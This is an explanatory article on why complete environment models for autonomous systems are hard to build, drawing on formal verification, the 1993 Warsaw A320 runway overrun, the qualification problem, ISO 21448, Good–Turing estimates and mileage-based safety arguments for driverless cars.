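# Specifying the operating environment of an autonomous system: why complete environment models are hard to build

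## What an environment model is and what a safety proof takes from it

An autonomous system is a machine or program, such as a driverless car, that senses its surroundings and acts on them with little or no human direction. Its operating environment is everything outside it that can affect whether it meets its requirements. For a car, this includes the road surface, the weather, parked vans, signals and everybody else on the road. Anyone who wants to show that the system is safe has to describe this environment first. An environment model is an explicit description of what the environment contains and how it can behave. Engineers use it for design, proof or testing.

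Complete environment models are hard to build, and nobody has built one for most systems that work in the open world. Any gap in a model is also a gap in the safety argument based on it. This is easiest to see in formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses mathematics to state requirements and prove that systems meet them.

### The closed loop

*Introspective Environment Modeling* (Seshia, 2019) uses the standard picture of a system S and an environment E joined in a loop. The environment's state, x_E, consists of the states of all the agents and objects in it. Sensors turn part of that state into readings, y. The system uses them to update its own internal state, x_S, and produces outputs, z, which actuators such as brakes and steering apply to the world. This changes x_E, and the sensors then produce new readings.

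Each run of the loop is a sequence of states. A specification, Φ, is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, and so it divides acceptable sequences from unacceptable ones. Seshia gives this one for an autonomous vehicle (AV):

G [ for every object o in Obj: dist(x_AV, x_o) > 0 ]

G means "at every moment", and Obj is the set of objects in the environment. The distance between the car and any other object must never be zero, meaning the car must never hit anything.

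*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017; first version 2016) describes a verifier that takes as inputs a system S, a model E of its environment and a property Φ. The verifier returns yes if S, running in E, satisfies Φ. Otherwise it returns no, usually with a counterexample, a run in which Φ fails. A yes covers every run that E permits, and only those, so it has no bearing on anything a real road produces that E does not permit. The proof takes the environment model as a premise and cannot check whether it matches the real environment.

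### The world and the machine

Software engineers had worked out the same dependence earlier. In *The meaning of requirements*, Michael Jackson (1997) separates the machine, meaning the computer and the software to be built, from the environment, the part of the world where people will observe and judge the machine's effects. Requirements belong to the environment. A passenger who presses a lift button wants the lift car to arrive and does not care about the values of variables in the controller. But the controller interacts with the world only through what Jackson calls shared phenomena, events and states that belong to both the machine and the environment, such as the states of the motor switch and the floor sensors.

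Physical facts have to fill the gap, and Jackson lists the ones needed for his lift. With the motor on and set to "up", the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds. The sensor at a floor is on while the car is anywhere from 8.25 inches below the floor to 0.25 inches above it. After the motor goes off, a rising car travels another 8 inches. So a controller that cuts the motor as soon as the sensor comes on will stop the car a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is good enough. If wear in the machinery increased the 8 inches to 12, the same correct code would stop the car 3.75 inches above the floor, high enough to trip people.

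Jackson's rule for such arguments is short:

E, S ⊢ R

E is the set of statements about the environment that are true whatever the machine does, often called domain knowledge. S specifies only the machine, describing its behaviour at the interface, and R is the requirement, which corresponds to Φ in the loop. The symbol ⊢ means that R can be deduced from E and S without further knowledge of the environment. Pamela Zave, who developed the framework with Jackson, summarises their 1997 paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" by saying that, for requirements, the environment is "the only thing".

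*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) illustrates the rule with a zoo turnstile, where entries must never exceed payments. The machine can detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier, but it cannot detect entries. However, pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, and nobody can push a locked barrier. Given these two facts, a controller that counts coins and pushes, and locks in time, can keep entries from exceeding payments. Jackson and Zave are more careful than most who write environment models, and state the second fact only for the case where lock and unlock signals alternate, because they do not know what the mechanism does otherwise.

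An error in E is easy to miss. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* gives the example of a controller that should release a car's handbrake when the driver wants to set off. The controller can't detect what the driver wants, so it relies on engine speed. The reasoning is that engine speed rises if and only if the driver presses the accelerator, and that drivers press the accelerator if and only if they want to set off. On a hot day the air conditioning also raises the engine speed, so the controller releases the handbrake even if the driver doesn't want to set off. Someone listing the surroundings of a handbrake controller would have had little reason to include the air conditioning.

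### Warsaw, 14 September 1993

The best-known failure of this kind is the crash of Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt. The plane landed at Warsaw in heavy rain while a storm front crossed the airport, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Of the 70 people on board, a pilot and a passenger died.

An A320 slows down on the runway with wheel brakes, thrust reversers and ground spoilers, which are wing panels that destroy lift and so press the wheels onto the ground. To prevent the spoilers and reversers from deploying fully in the air, the aircraft's software locked them until it detected signs of a landing. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) sets out the conditions. The spoilers could deploy only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, which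 took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if wheel speed was above 72 knots on both. The reversers could deploy only if both shock absorbers were compressed. The wheel brakes had a separate condition, also based on wheel speed. The crew could not override the lock on the spoilers and reversers.

Put in Jackson's form, for the spoilers, the argument looks like this:

- Requirement: once the pilots have selected them, the spoilers extend if and only if the aircraft is on the runway.
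- Machine specification: once the pilots have selected them, the spoilers extend if and only if the landing signal is on, where "on" means enough load or enough wheel speed on both sides.
- Environment assumption: the landing signal is on if and only if the aircraft is on the runway.

The requirement does follow from the other two. An environment assumption is a statement about the environment that must be true for a guarantee about the system to hold. This one has two halves, which protect against different accidents. The first half, "if the signal is on, the aircraft is on the runway", ensures that the spoilers stay in during flight. The second half, "if the aircraft is on the runway, the signal is on", ensures that they are available after touchdown, but it was false for nine seconds at Warsaw.

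The crew had been warned of wind shear, so they flew the approach faster than usual, and they landed with an 18-knot tailwind, above the limit of 10. The right gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The recorders registered the left gear's touchdown nine seconds and 755 metres later. The spoilers and reversers started to work only then, with 1,275 metres left. The aircraft was still moving at 72 knots when it reached the end of the runway.

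Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, reconstructed the forces involved. At 149 knots, roughly the speed at which the nose wheel came down, the wings were still carrying 49.5 tonnes of an aircraft that weighed about 59. That left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels, but the two shock absorbers needed 6.3 tonnes each, or 12.6 in total. The spoilers would have removed the lift, but the software held them back until enough of the lift had gone. The wheel-speed test did not release them either. The runway was under standing water, three of the main tyres had worn treads, and by Leyman's account the tyres aquaplaned, riding on the water without spinning up. Van Lamsweerde states the suspect assumption, which is that the wheels are turning if and only if the plane is moving on the runway.

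The sources differ slightly on what that test requires. The commission's version requires speed on both main gears, so a left wheel held off the ground would have prevented the test from being met on a dry runway too, whereas Leyman describes a test that one spinning wheel could satisfy. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin rewrote the crew manual's account of the braking systems in a formal notation, which helped to expose ambiguities and omissions in the manual.

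The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause of the accident and treated the design of the braking system as a further influence. Leyman's calculations support the view that the assumption behind that design and the crew's approach both mattered. The aircraft needed 3,160 metres to stop and, by Leyman's figures, had 2,830. Without the delay in braking, it would have needed 2,745 and would have stopped with 85 metres to spare. If the crew had kept within the speed and tailwind limits in Lufthansa's manual, it would have needed only 2,225, because a slower aircraft would have pressed both shock absorbers down at once. Leyman saw little use in singling out one cause, and that seems right.

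Nothing in either account suggests that the software departed from its specification. The assumption behind the specification was also reasonable over most of the range in which pilots use the aircraft. Leyman estimates that the logic worked at up to 23 knots above normal approach speed. The airline's manual allowed up to 20 knots above, and flight 2904 came in at 29 above. Designers of automated vehicles try to record such limits in an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which an automated system is designed to operate.

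### From device drivers to city traffic

Jackson gives a general reason to expect more failures like the one at Warsaw. Engineers have built computers so carefully that, for practical purposes, they behave as their manuals describe. No one has engineered the physical world to match a description, and any general statement about it may have an unlimited number of exceptions.

The classic successes of formal verification mostly avoid the difficulty, because the environment in them is also computing equipment. Seshia's examples are cache coherence protocols, the rules by which processors keep their separate copies of the same memory in agreement, and device drivers, the programs through which an operating system runs a piece of hardware. In both, the variables at the interface are well defined, and the environment can influence the system only through them. The verifier does not need to know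 which requests will arrive or in what order, because the model can allow every possible sequence. Such a model is over-approximate, meaning that it permits more behaviour than will ever occur. It is still safe to use in a proof, because a system that satisfies Φ under all the behaviour the model permits also satisfies it under the behaviour that occurs.

Both parts of this method fail for a car in rush-hour traffic. If the model allows every nearby vehicle to do anything it physically could, one of them will swerve across the car's path too late for the car to respond. The verifier then reports collisions that no real driver would cause, and Seshia and colleagues expect so many of these spurious reports that verification becomes useless in practice. They also doubt that anyone can list the environment's variables. The first of their five challenges for verified AI is to model an environment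 so that one can still prove guarantees about the system despite considerable uncertainty about its surroundings.

### Three grades of uncertainty

"Uncertain" covers several situations, and Seshia sorts them into three grades.

In the mildest case, the modeller knows which variables matter and which equations govern them, but not the values of some parameters. Braking on an unfamiliar surface is an example. Stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is speed and a is deceleration. Seshia quotes typical distances of 24 to 48 metres from 20 metres per second, depending on the road, which corresponds to a deceleration between about 8.3 and 4.2 metres per second squared. Engineers can measure that range, or estimate it from data, and then prove the car safe for the worst value in it.

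When the dynamics are unknown, the modeller knows the variables but not the law that governs how they change. In Seshia's example, an autonomous car overtakes a slow line of five others, and its laser sensor measures the position and speed of each one perfectly. Any of the five may pull out, but the sensor's measurements don't determine whether one will, and there is no agreed equation with parameters that an experiment could measure. The modeller has to choose the form of the law as well as its parameters, and records of past traffic constrain that choice only in the situations they contain.

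The worst case is an unknown variable, an agent or feature of the environment that matters to the outcome but is missing from the model. For example, a street model might include the position and velocity of every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian but have no entry for a fire hose lying across the road. Widening a range or learning a law can't fix this, because the model has no variable for the hose. Unknown variables also make the specification hard to use. Seshia's formula quantifies over Obj, the set of all objects, so nobody can check during a drive whether it holds without knowing what is in Obj. On van Lamsweerde's reading, Warsaw is another example, because the assumption linked wheel rotation to motion along the runway and had no term for the depth of the water.

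Seshia considers the second and third grades much harder than the first. He proposes to address those two by using the system's design to compute the assumptions the system depends on.

### When the data stand in for the model

Designers often use machine learning because the environment is too complicated to write down. This helps the car cope with the street, but it makes verification harder because the designers of a learned component usually specify its environment only implicitly, through the data. A pedestrian detector, for example, is trained on a large collection of labelled images, which are the nearest thing it has to an environment model. They specify the right answer for a finite number of inputs and leave it open for all the others. A reviewer can read through a written model and check whether it includes a fire hose, but it is much harder to notice what is missing from a few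 million photographs.

Learning the environment's behaviour from data does not restore the missing variables either. Seshia and colleagues discuss modelling human drivers with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their actions. Its accuracy depends on the amount and quality of the data and on features that a designer chooses by hand. The learned model, like a written one, therefore lacks any feature the designer left out.

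The reliability required of safety-critical systems makes it difficult to replace E with a good testing record. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, puts the target at around 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, a level that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee. That is one failure in a hundred million hours, or about 11,400 years of continuous operation. No test programme for a single vehicle comes near that. A fleet could accumulate the hours much faster, but its record would be evidence only for environments like the ones it had driven in, and determining which environments are sufficiently alike requires an environment model.

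## Objects and conditions missing from the list

Most environment models start as a list of things that could matter. A fire hose lying across the road is an unknown variable if nobody listed it, and the natural remedy is to add an entry for hoses. The list then needs entries for a fallen power line, a mattress, and a kitchen chair that a resident is using to reserve a parking space. Each entry improves the model, but the modeller cannot tell how many more are needed. Researchers in artificial intelligence encountered this problem long before anyone tried to certify a driverless car.

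### The qualification problem

*Circumscription* (McCarthy, 1980) revisits McCarthy's earlier proposal for a program that would store common sense as sentences of logic and decide what to do by deduction. Such a program needs rules that give the conditions under which an action succeeds. To cross a river in a rowboat, for example, the oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. In practice, no finite list of conditions guarantees success, because someone can always think of another, even after so many have been added that the rule is almost impossible to apply. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

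He illustrates it with an old puzzle, in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. A solver suggests walking to a bridge half a mile upstream. He is told that there is no bridge, so he proposes a helicopter. When he hears the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak, and then that a sea monster might swallow it. Adding a sentence to the puzzle can rule out any one of these possibilities, but the solver can then raise another.

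Most people solve the puzzle by assuming that whatever it doesn't mention is absent. McCarthy formalized this assumption as a rule called circumscription, under which the only things that have a property are those that must have it given the known facts. If the facts are that A, B and C are blocks, circumscription implies that there are no other blocks. If we then add the fact that D is a block, that conclusion no longer follows. In ordinary deduction, by contrast, a conclusion still follows when premises are added.

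An engineer who lists the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians on a street, and then treats them as "every object" in Seshia's collision formula, is assuming that the list is complete. If it isn't, the formula doesn't cover the whole street. Convention permits this assumption in puzzles, but McCarthy regarded it elsewhere as a conjecture that a sensible person would check.

Assigning probabilities doesn't fill the gaps in the list, because a probability distribution over the listed possibilities leaves out whatever the list leaves out. McCarthy argues against treating the sea monster as merely very unlikely, because people settle on the normal reading of the puzzle before they have considered sea monsters, and so never give them a probability.

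McCarthy's remedy was to add a general exception to the rule, so that it becomes "a boat can cross the river unless something prevents it". The program then concludes that the boat is usable unless its facts imply that something prevents the crossing. This keeps the rule short, but a car that reasoned this way about the road ahead would drive over a hose if its facts did not include hoses. The exception helps only if the system can detect that something is wrong without knowing in advance what it might be.

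### Thirty attributes, four values each

Even a complete list of attributes would leave too many cases to examine, because attributes combine. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, write the number of possible states as a product:

|Ω| = |Ω₁| × |Ω₂| × … × |Ω_d|

Here d is the number of attributes and |Ω_i| is the number of values attribute i can take. A model with 30 attributes, such as rain, light, road surface and the type of vehicle ahead, each with four possible values, has 4³⁰ combinations, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. A simulator that ran a million of them every second would need about 36,500 years to finish.

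Four values is also a coarse division. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of self-driving cars, gives the example of a data set that contains dry days and wet days but no road that is still damp after rain. A learned component could treat the damp road as dry or as wet, with no good reason for either.

Testers often respond to the explosion in combinations with pairwise testing, which requires every value of each attribute to appear at least once with every value of each other attribute. Thirty attributes with four values each form 435 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, for a total of 6,960. Each test gives every attribute a value, so it covers 435 of these combinations at once. A well-designed set of about 40 tests can cover all 6,960, whereas testing every combination of all thirty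 attributes would take about 10¹⁸ tests.

The saving depends on faults appearing when only one or two attributes have particular values. Three attributes can be combined in 259,840 ways, and 40 tests can include at most 162,400 of these, so at least 37 per cent go untested, and some of those will matter. Koopman describes a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then drive on. If the person is a road worker and the pole is loose, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". A pairwise set is sure to include a person with a stop sign, a stop sign with a loose pole, and a person with a loose pole, but it might not include a test with all three. The damage at Warsaw also came from a combination of three conditions: a tailwind, a fast approach and standing water.

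Pairwise testing also inherits every omission in the list. A hose that is not an attribute is in none of the 6,960 combinations.

### The four areas of ISO 21448

The international standard ISO 21448 addresses this difficulty in cars. It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. These are gaps in the specification or limits in performance, not broken parts. The standard would cover a car with a flaw like the one in the A320's braking logic, where every component did what its designers had specified.

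The standard sorts driving scenarios by two questions: whether the developer knows of the scenario, and whether it makes the system behave hazardously.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Suppose a car would drive over a fire hose at speed, and this is dangerous. The scenario is in Area 3 until someone at the company thinks of hoses. It moves to Area 2 when an engineer writes it down, and to Area 1 when the software handles it properly. If the car would have stopped for the hose anyway, the scenario was in Area 4 from the start, and its absence from the list did no harm.

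For Area 2, developers test the scenarios and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They cannot do that for Area 3 because the scenarios are not yet known. The standard instead calls for developers to find as many unknown hazardous scenarios as possible, then argue that the likelihood of meeting one of the rest is sufficiently small. It also requires the manufacturer to keep observing its vehicles after release and resolve the problems that turn up.

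Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023) point out in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* that the SOTIF standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk, but no way to measure how large the set of hazardous scenarios is and no metric for how completely a set of scenarios covers the real world. They consider complete coverage essential for calculating the residual risk, but infeasible to reach. They reviewed 159 articles on generating test scenarios, using a scheme that divides a scenario into five levels: the road itself, its signs and markings, temporary changes such as construction sites, moving things, and weather. The articles concentrated on moving things. They concluded that the scenarios these techniques generate do not meet the standard's requirements.

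Their review stops at the end of 2022, but the problem is still open. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) lists modelling an unpredictable physical environment among the challenges of verification. ISO started work on a second edition of the standard in July 2026.

Some critics object to the whole approach of listing hazards and then dealing with each. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, object that the terminology of industry safety standards emphasises risk from specifically identified hazards. Sifakis and Harel (2023), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, similarly criticise risk analysis for assuming that engineers can analyse the causes of risk exhaustively and build in a countermeasure to each at the design stage, which they consider unrealistic for an environment as complex as a road. ISO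 21448 at least has a category for unlisted hazards, though whether a developer can quantify it is a statistical question.

### Estimating what has not turned up yet

Estimating the chance of an event that nobody has thought of sounds impossible, but a method has existed since 1953, when the statistician I. J. Good published an idea that he credited to Alan Turing. Ecologists use related methods to estimate how many species they have missed. The Good–Turing estimate is:

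chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

The probability that the next event is of a new kind is estimated as f₁/n, where n is the number of events so far and f₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. If a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual events, and 300 kinds appear only once, the estimate is 300/10,000, or 3 per cent. About 30 of the next thousand unusual events should then be of kinds not in the log.

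The estimate f₁/n works because the next event should be much like those already in the log. An event in the log would have been new to someone who had seen only the others if its kind occurs just once. This is true of 300 of the 10,000 events, so the chance that the next event is of an unseen kind should be about 3 per cent. If kind i has probability p_i, the expected value of f₁/n is the sum over all kinds of p_i(1 − p_i)ⁿ⁻¹, and the chance that the next event is of an unseen kind is the sum of p_i(1 − p_i)ⁿ. Each term in the second sum is the matching term in the first multiplied by 1 − p_i, which is very close to 1 for any kind rare enough to have stayed out of a long log.

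The estimate has a sampling error, and *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (2021) gives its worst case for a given number of events and kinds. Two other problems are larger. The formula assumes that events are independent and come from an unchanging, representatively sampled source, so an estimate from a log of dry cities doesn't apply to snow. The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. If an analyst describes events so finely that no two match, every kind occurs once and the estimate is 100 per cent. If "obstacle in road" is a single kind, the hose will never count as new.

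Pal and colleagues show how strongly the division into states matters. One of their data sets contained 1,533 five-second windows of recordings from motion sensors worn by two people. Sorting the windows by activity alone gave 14 states. Adding six ranges of sensor tilt raised the number to 44, and adding three levels of movement intensity raised it to 78. With a still finer division, about 95 per cent of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples. They found the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code.

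The paper's abstract describes a Good–Turing calculation, but according to the paper's description of its methods, the probabilities are the observed frequencies, which give an unseen state a probability of zero. The 95 per cent is therefore the share of the sample that fell into thinly populated states, and it leaves out states that nobody recorded. It is good evidence that data quickly become sparse as descriptions become finer, but weaker evidence about how much a deployed system will meet for the first time.

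A safety engineer also needs to know how bad the new events will be, which f₁/n doesn't measure. Pal and colleagues offer a version that weights each state by its risk, but nobody can weight a state they haven't imagined. Koopman compares the problem to the American Powerball lottery, where the grand prize is the most important outcome but the odds of winning it are about 1 in 292 million. A million tickets would almost certainly not include a grand prize winner, and severe crashes are similarly rare per mile.

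### A hundred kinds of surprise or a hundred thousand

An obvious way to deal with unlisted events is to drive until something goes wrong, fix it and drive on. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) uses two hypothetical cases to show that the failure rate alone is not enough to tell whether this approach will succeed.

A distribution has a heavy tail, in the sense used here, when very rare kinds of event are so numerous that together they make up much of the total. In both a short-tailed and a heavy-tailed example, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and the developer tests it for a billion miles. The short-tailed example has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. The heavy-tailed example has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles.

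| After 1 billion miles of testing | Short tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises met | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds met | 100 | about 995 |
| Kinds met exactly once | about 0 | about 990 |
| Good–Turing chance that the next surprise is new | about 0% | about 99% |
| Miles between surprises once the developer has fixed every kind met | many billions | 1.01 million |

The failure rates, the number of surprises met and the last figure for the heavy tail are Koopman's or follow directly from his numbers, and the other figures are calculated from the same assumptions. With a short tail, the developer has seen every kind of surprise about ten times and can hope to have fixed them all. If the tail is heavy, the developer has fixed nearly a thousand real problems, but the car is only 1 per cent safer. Halving the rate of surprises would then take about 69 billion miles, even if every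 fix worked at the first attempt, compared with 69 million miles for the short tail.

The two developers would see the same number of failures, so they could tell which case they were in from the Good–Turing count but not from the total. If nearly every surprise in a log is the only one of its kind, that is a strong sign that working through the log will not help much.

Koopman presents the heavy tail as a possibility rather than a measured result. He put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his 2018 slide, and in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) he wrote that such a distribution "could" defeat a process of driving, failing and fixing. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) applies the same condition to ISO 21448. If the events that trigger hazardous behaviour have a heavy tail, it may cost too much to find enough of Area 3 to be confident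 about the rest, even when all the evidence on known hazards looks good.

Koopman is more pessimistic in his 2026 essay. He writes that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars and realised that there are too many edge cases to catch them all. He thinks it could easily take a decade to catch enough of them, if anyone can. One reason is combinations of ordinary things, and another is local customs. Drivers near a school behave differently on the first day of term, and pedestrians behave differently on Halloween. Koopman adds that retraining a system on a failure doesn't always fix that failure. He suspects this is a weakness of end-to-end learning, in which a single learned system turns sensor data into driving commands, but he calls that speculation.

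To settle whether the distribution of surprises has a heavy tail, we would need a published count of the kinds of surprise a large fleet has met exactly once, under a sensible definition of "kind". Without that count, a heavy tail is a plausible assumption with good reasons behind it, and a developer takes a greater risk by assuming a short tail.

### 275 million miles without a death

One could instead use mileage to judge whether a car is safe, without listing hazards. If the car drives far enough without harming anybody, the unlisted hazards must be rare, whatever they are. Kalra and Paddock calculated the distance required in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report.

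Let F be the chance of a failure in any one mile, and let R = 1 − F be the chance of getting through that mile without one. If every mile carries the same risk and the miles are independent, the chance of n clean miles in a row is Rⁿ. A car that was only just as bad as the benchmark would have that chance of a clean record by luck. The confidence C that a clean record gives is therefore

C = 1 − Rⁿ, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln R

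In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so the death rate per mile, F, was 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The probability of driving a mile without a death, R, is 1 − F. To show with 95 per cent confidence that autonomous cars have a death rate no higher than this, they would have to drive ln 0.05 / ln R miles without a death. That is about −3.00 / (−1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. At this confidence level, the distance required without a failure is about three times the average distance between failures.

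This is the smallest of the figures for deaths, because it assumes no deaths during the test. A single death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles by the same reasoning. It takes 11 billion miles to show that a car's death rate is 20 per cent below the human one, with 95 per cent confidence and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists, and 215 billion miles to show that it is 5 per cent below. Less serious events require fewer miles because they are more common. With no failures, 3.9 million miles would be enough for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

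When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet had 55 cars and about 1.3 million autonomous miles, and they concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by driving them before release. Fleets have grown enormously since, and Waymo's driverless cars have now covered roughly the distance they calculated, but only after they had begun carrying passengers. A message in a 2025 mailing-list discussion, quoted by Les in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, compares this with certifying airliners. Regulators can see afterwards that most types have had few accidents, but at certification they have to decide whether a new type will be an exception.

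The formula also has an easily overlooked condition, that R stays the same for all n miles. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini from that discussion, who describes this as an assumption that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Koopman (2025) replied in the same thread that every software update or change in the operating environment could invalidate the earlier experience.

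New software has its own R, which miles driven on the old software don't measure. If a developer released an update every week and counted only the miles driven since, 100 cars running non-stop would collect about 420,000 miles between updates. A week without a death would then show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the death rate was below about 710 per 100 million miles, some 650 times the human rate. Most updates are small, and it would be absurd to discard all the earlier evidence after each one, but showing that an update has only small effects requires evidence about the software, which counting miles doesn't supply. Sifakis and Harel note that makers of autonomous vehicles can now change critical software over the air, contrary to standard engineering practice.

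A change in the environment has the same effect, even if the code stays the same. A fleet that moves to a new city, or stays in a city where electric scooters arrive, meets a different mix of events from the mix sampled in its record. Changes to the code or the environment also undermine the Good–Turing estimate and the sorting of scenarios under ISO 21448. An update can move a scenario in that sorting from "not hazardous" to "hazardous" without anyone noticing.

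### General rules in place of lists

However, many things missing from the model don't affect the right action, such as the colour of a parked van. A general rule like "do not drive into anything" covers many of the others, since a car can avoid a fire hose without identifying it. A well-designed system may need to distinguish only a few thousand of the 10¹⁸ combinations. Pal and colleagues account for this with an "effective" number of states, which physical constraints and deliberate simplification can make much smaller than the full product.

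Koopman's 2018 talk describes a way to build such a rule into a machine. One subsystem, the doer, drives the vehicle and may use machine learning. A second, much simpler subsystem, the checker, contains a description of the safe region, called a safety envelope, and takes over when the vehicle leaves it. To stay simple, the description can leave out some states that are in fact safe. Safety depends entirely on the checker, so engineers can verify the checker by conventional methods and do not need to trust the doer. If the envelope requires enough clear road ahead to stop in, it covers hoses, mattresses and kitchen chairs without listing them.

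This implements McCarthy's placeholder by having the vehicle drive on unless something is in the way. It removes much of Area 3, and any serious design should include it, but it fails in several kinds of situation.

The sensors may not report an object, in which case the checker cannot apply its rule about obstacles to it. They may miss a hose, for example, because it is low and thin. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones.

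Road conditions can also be hazards. Spilled oil or sand can make a dry road slippery, and then the envelope is wrong because its stopping distance assumes a certain level of friction. The stopping distances Seshia quotes are twice as long on the worst surface as on the best. A checker that keeps only the shorter distance clear is safe only on the best surface, so the road surface has to go back on the list.

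Sometimes the meaning of an object matters more than its position. A loose stop sign takes up no more of the road than a fixed one, but it may not mean the same thing. A checker that looks only for free space would accept an empty lane behind a "road closed" sign. A school crossing guard's stop sign is an instruction only when the guard holds it up. Nobody can write a general rule for these cases without saying what the objects are, which means listing them.

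Caution can also be dangerous. A car that stops for every unidentified shape will stop for steam and plastic bags, sometimes with a lorry close behind. Pulling over is usually sensible when the car can't interpret a situation, but if it has just hit someone who is now underneath it, any movement may be the worst response.

In many of these cases, robotaxis call a person for help. Koopman thinks the technology is not currently viable for general use without these remote assistants, except under very restricted conditions, and he doesn't object to them if companies use them safely. A person who has never seen a particular situation can often tell that something is odd and find a way through it. But the car has to recognise that it needs help, and learned components tend to be overconfident in situations that were missing from their training. The assistant then has to understand the scene, which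 may take tens of seconds, and still have the time and the controls to respond. Assistants also make mistakes that the car cannot catch, such as misjudging the colour of a traffic light. A power cut can also confuse a large part of a fleet at once, when the company has staffed its control room for an ordinary day.

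## Predicting other drivers, pedestrians and machines

Whether a car can safely pull out depends on where the other vehicles and people will be a few seconds later. An environment model may not show this even if it lists the exact position and speed of every object nearby. In Seshia's example of a slow line of traffic, perfect measurements did not reveal which of the five cars would pull out. So the model also needs an assumption about how the agents it lists behave.

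### Why worst-case models rule out almost every plan

The most cautious approach is to assume that other agents might do anything they physically can. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, shows why this fails. It calls an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it. In its example, a car on a multi-lane road has other vehicles in front, behind and on both sides. Any of them could steer or brake into the middle car, which can do nothing to rule that out. A car that had to avoid this position could never use a road with more than two lanes.

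The margins are small. If two cars are side by side, 1.5 metres apart, and one accelerates sideways towards the other at 4 metres per second squared (m/s²), it closes the gap in 0.87 seconds. A pedestrian at the kerb can step out when a moving car is a metre away, and somebody can drive into a parked car, so no speed, including zero, is absolutely safe.

Any usable model therefore has to exclude some things that people can do. This exclusion is an environment assumption, like the one about the landing signal at Warsaw.

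### Noisy rationality

One plausible assumption is that people mostly do what gets them to their goal. Noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, turns this into probabilities:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

P(a | s) is the probability that a person in situation s takes action a. Q(s, a) is the value of that action to the person. The sum runs over every action a′ open to them. The number β sets how strongly value determines choice. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large they almost always take the best action.

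Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, used this formula to fly a small quadcopter around a walking person. In their model, the value of a step is minus the total distance the person will have walked on reaching the goal. Suppose someone is five metres from a door. A one-metre step straight towards it leaves four metres, for a total of five. A one-metre step almost sideways leaves five metres, for a total of six. The two steps differ in value by 1, and if they are the only options, the formula gives these probabilities:

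| β | Step towards the door | Step sideways |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

Now suppose the person is going to a window that the model doesn't list as a goal, instead of to the door. The sideways step may be the best one for reaching the window, yet at β = 10 the model gives it a chance of about 1 in 22,000. The model divides all its probability according to the goals it contains, so when the real goal is missing, a high β gives the wrong movements a high probability. An unlisted obstacle, such as coffee on the floor, has the same effect. Fisac and colleagues let their quadcopter follow any plan with a collision probability of up to 1 per cent, but that probability is calculated from the same model, so it is wrong whenever the model is wrong.

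The proposed remedy is to treat β as a measure of how well the model fits, rather than how rational the person is, and to update the estimate of β with Bayes' rule after every step. Suppose the robot starts with even odds between β = 0.05 and β = 10. If the person steps towards the door, the probability of β = 10 rises from 50 to 66 per cent. If they step sideways, it falls to about 0.01 per cent. The robot therefore loses confidence in its model much faster than it gains it, which is safer than the reverse.

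Fisac and colleagues tested this on 48 recorded walks by 16 people, with a simulated quadcopter flying through each recording. When people walked straight to a known goal, updating β made little difference. When they walked around a coffee spill missing from the model, the quadcopter that updated β stayed further from them than quadcopters with β fixed at 0.05 or 10, and arrived sooner. When people headed for a goal the model didn't list, the quadcopter that updated β kept about the same distance as the others but arrived several seconds sooner.

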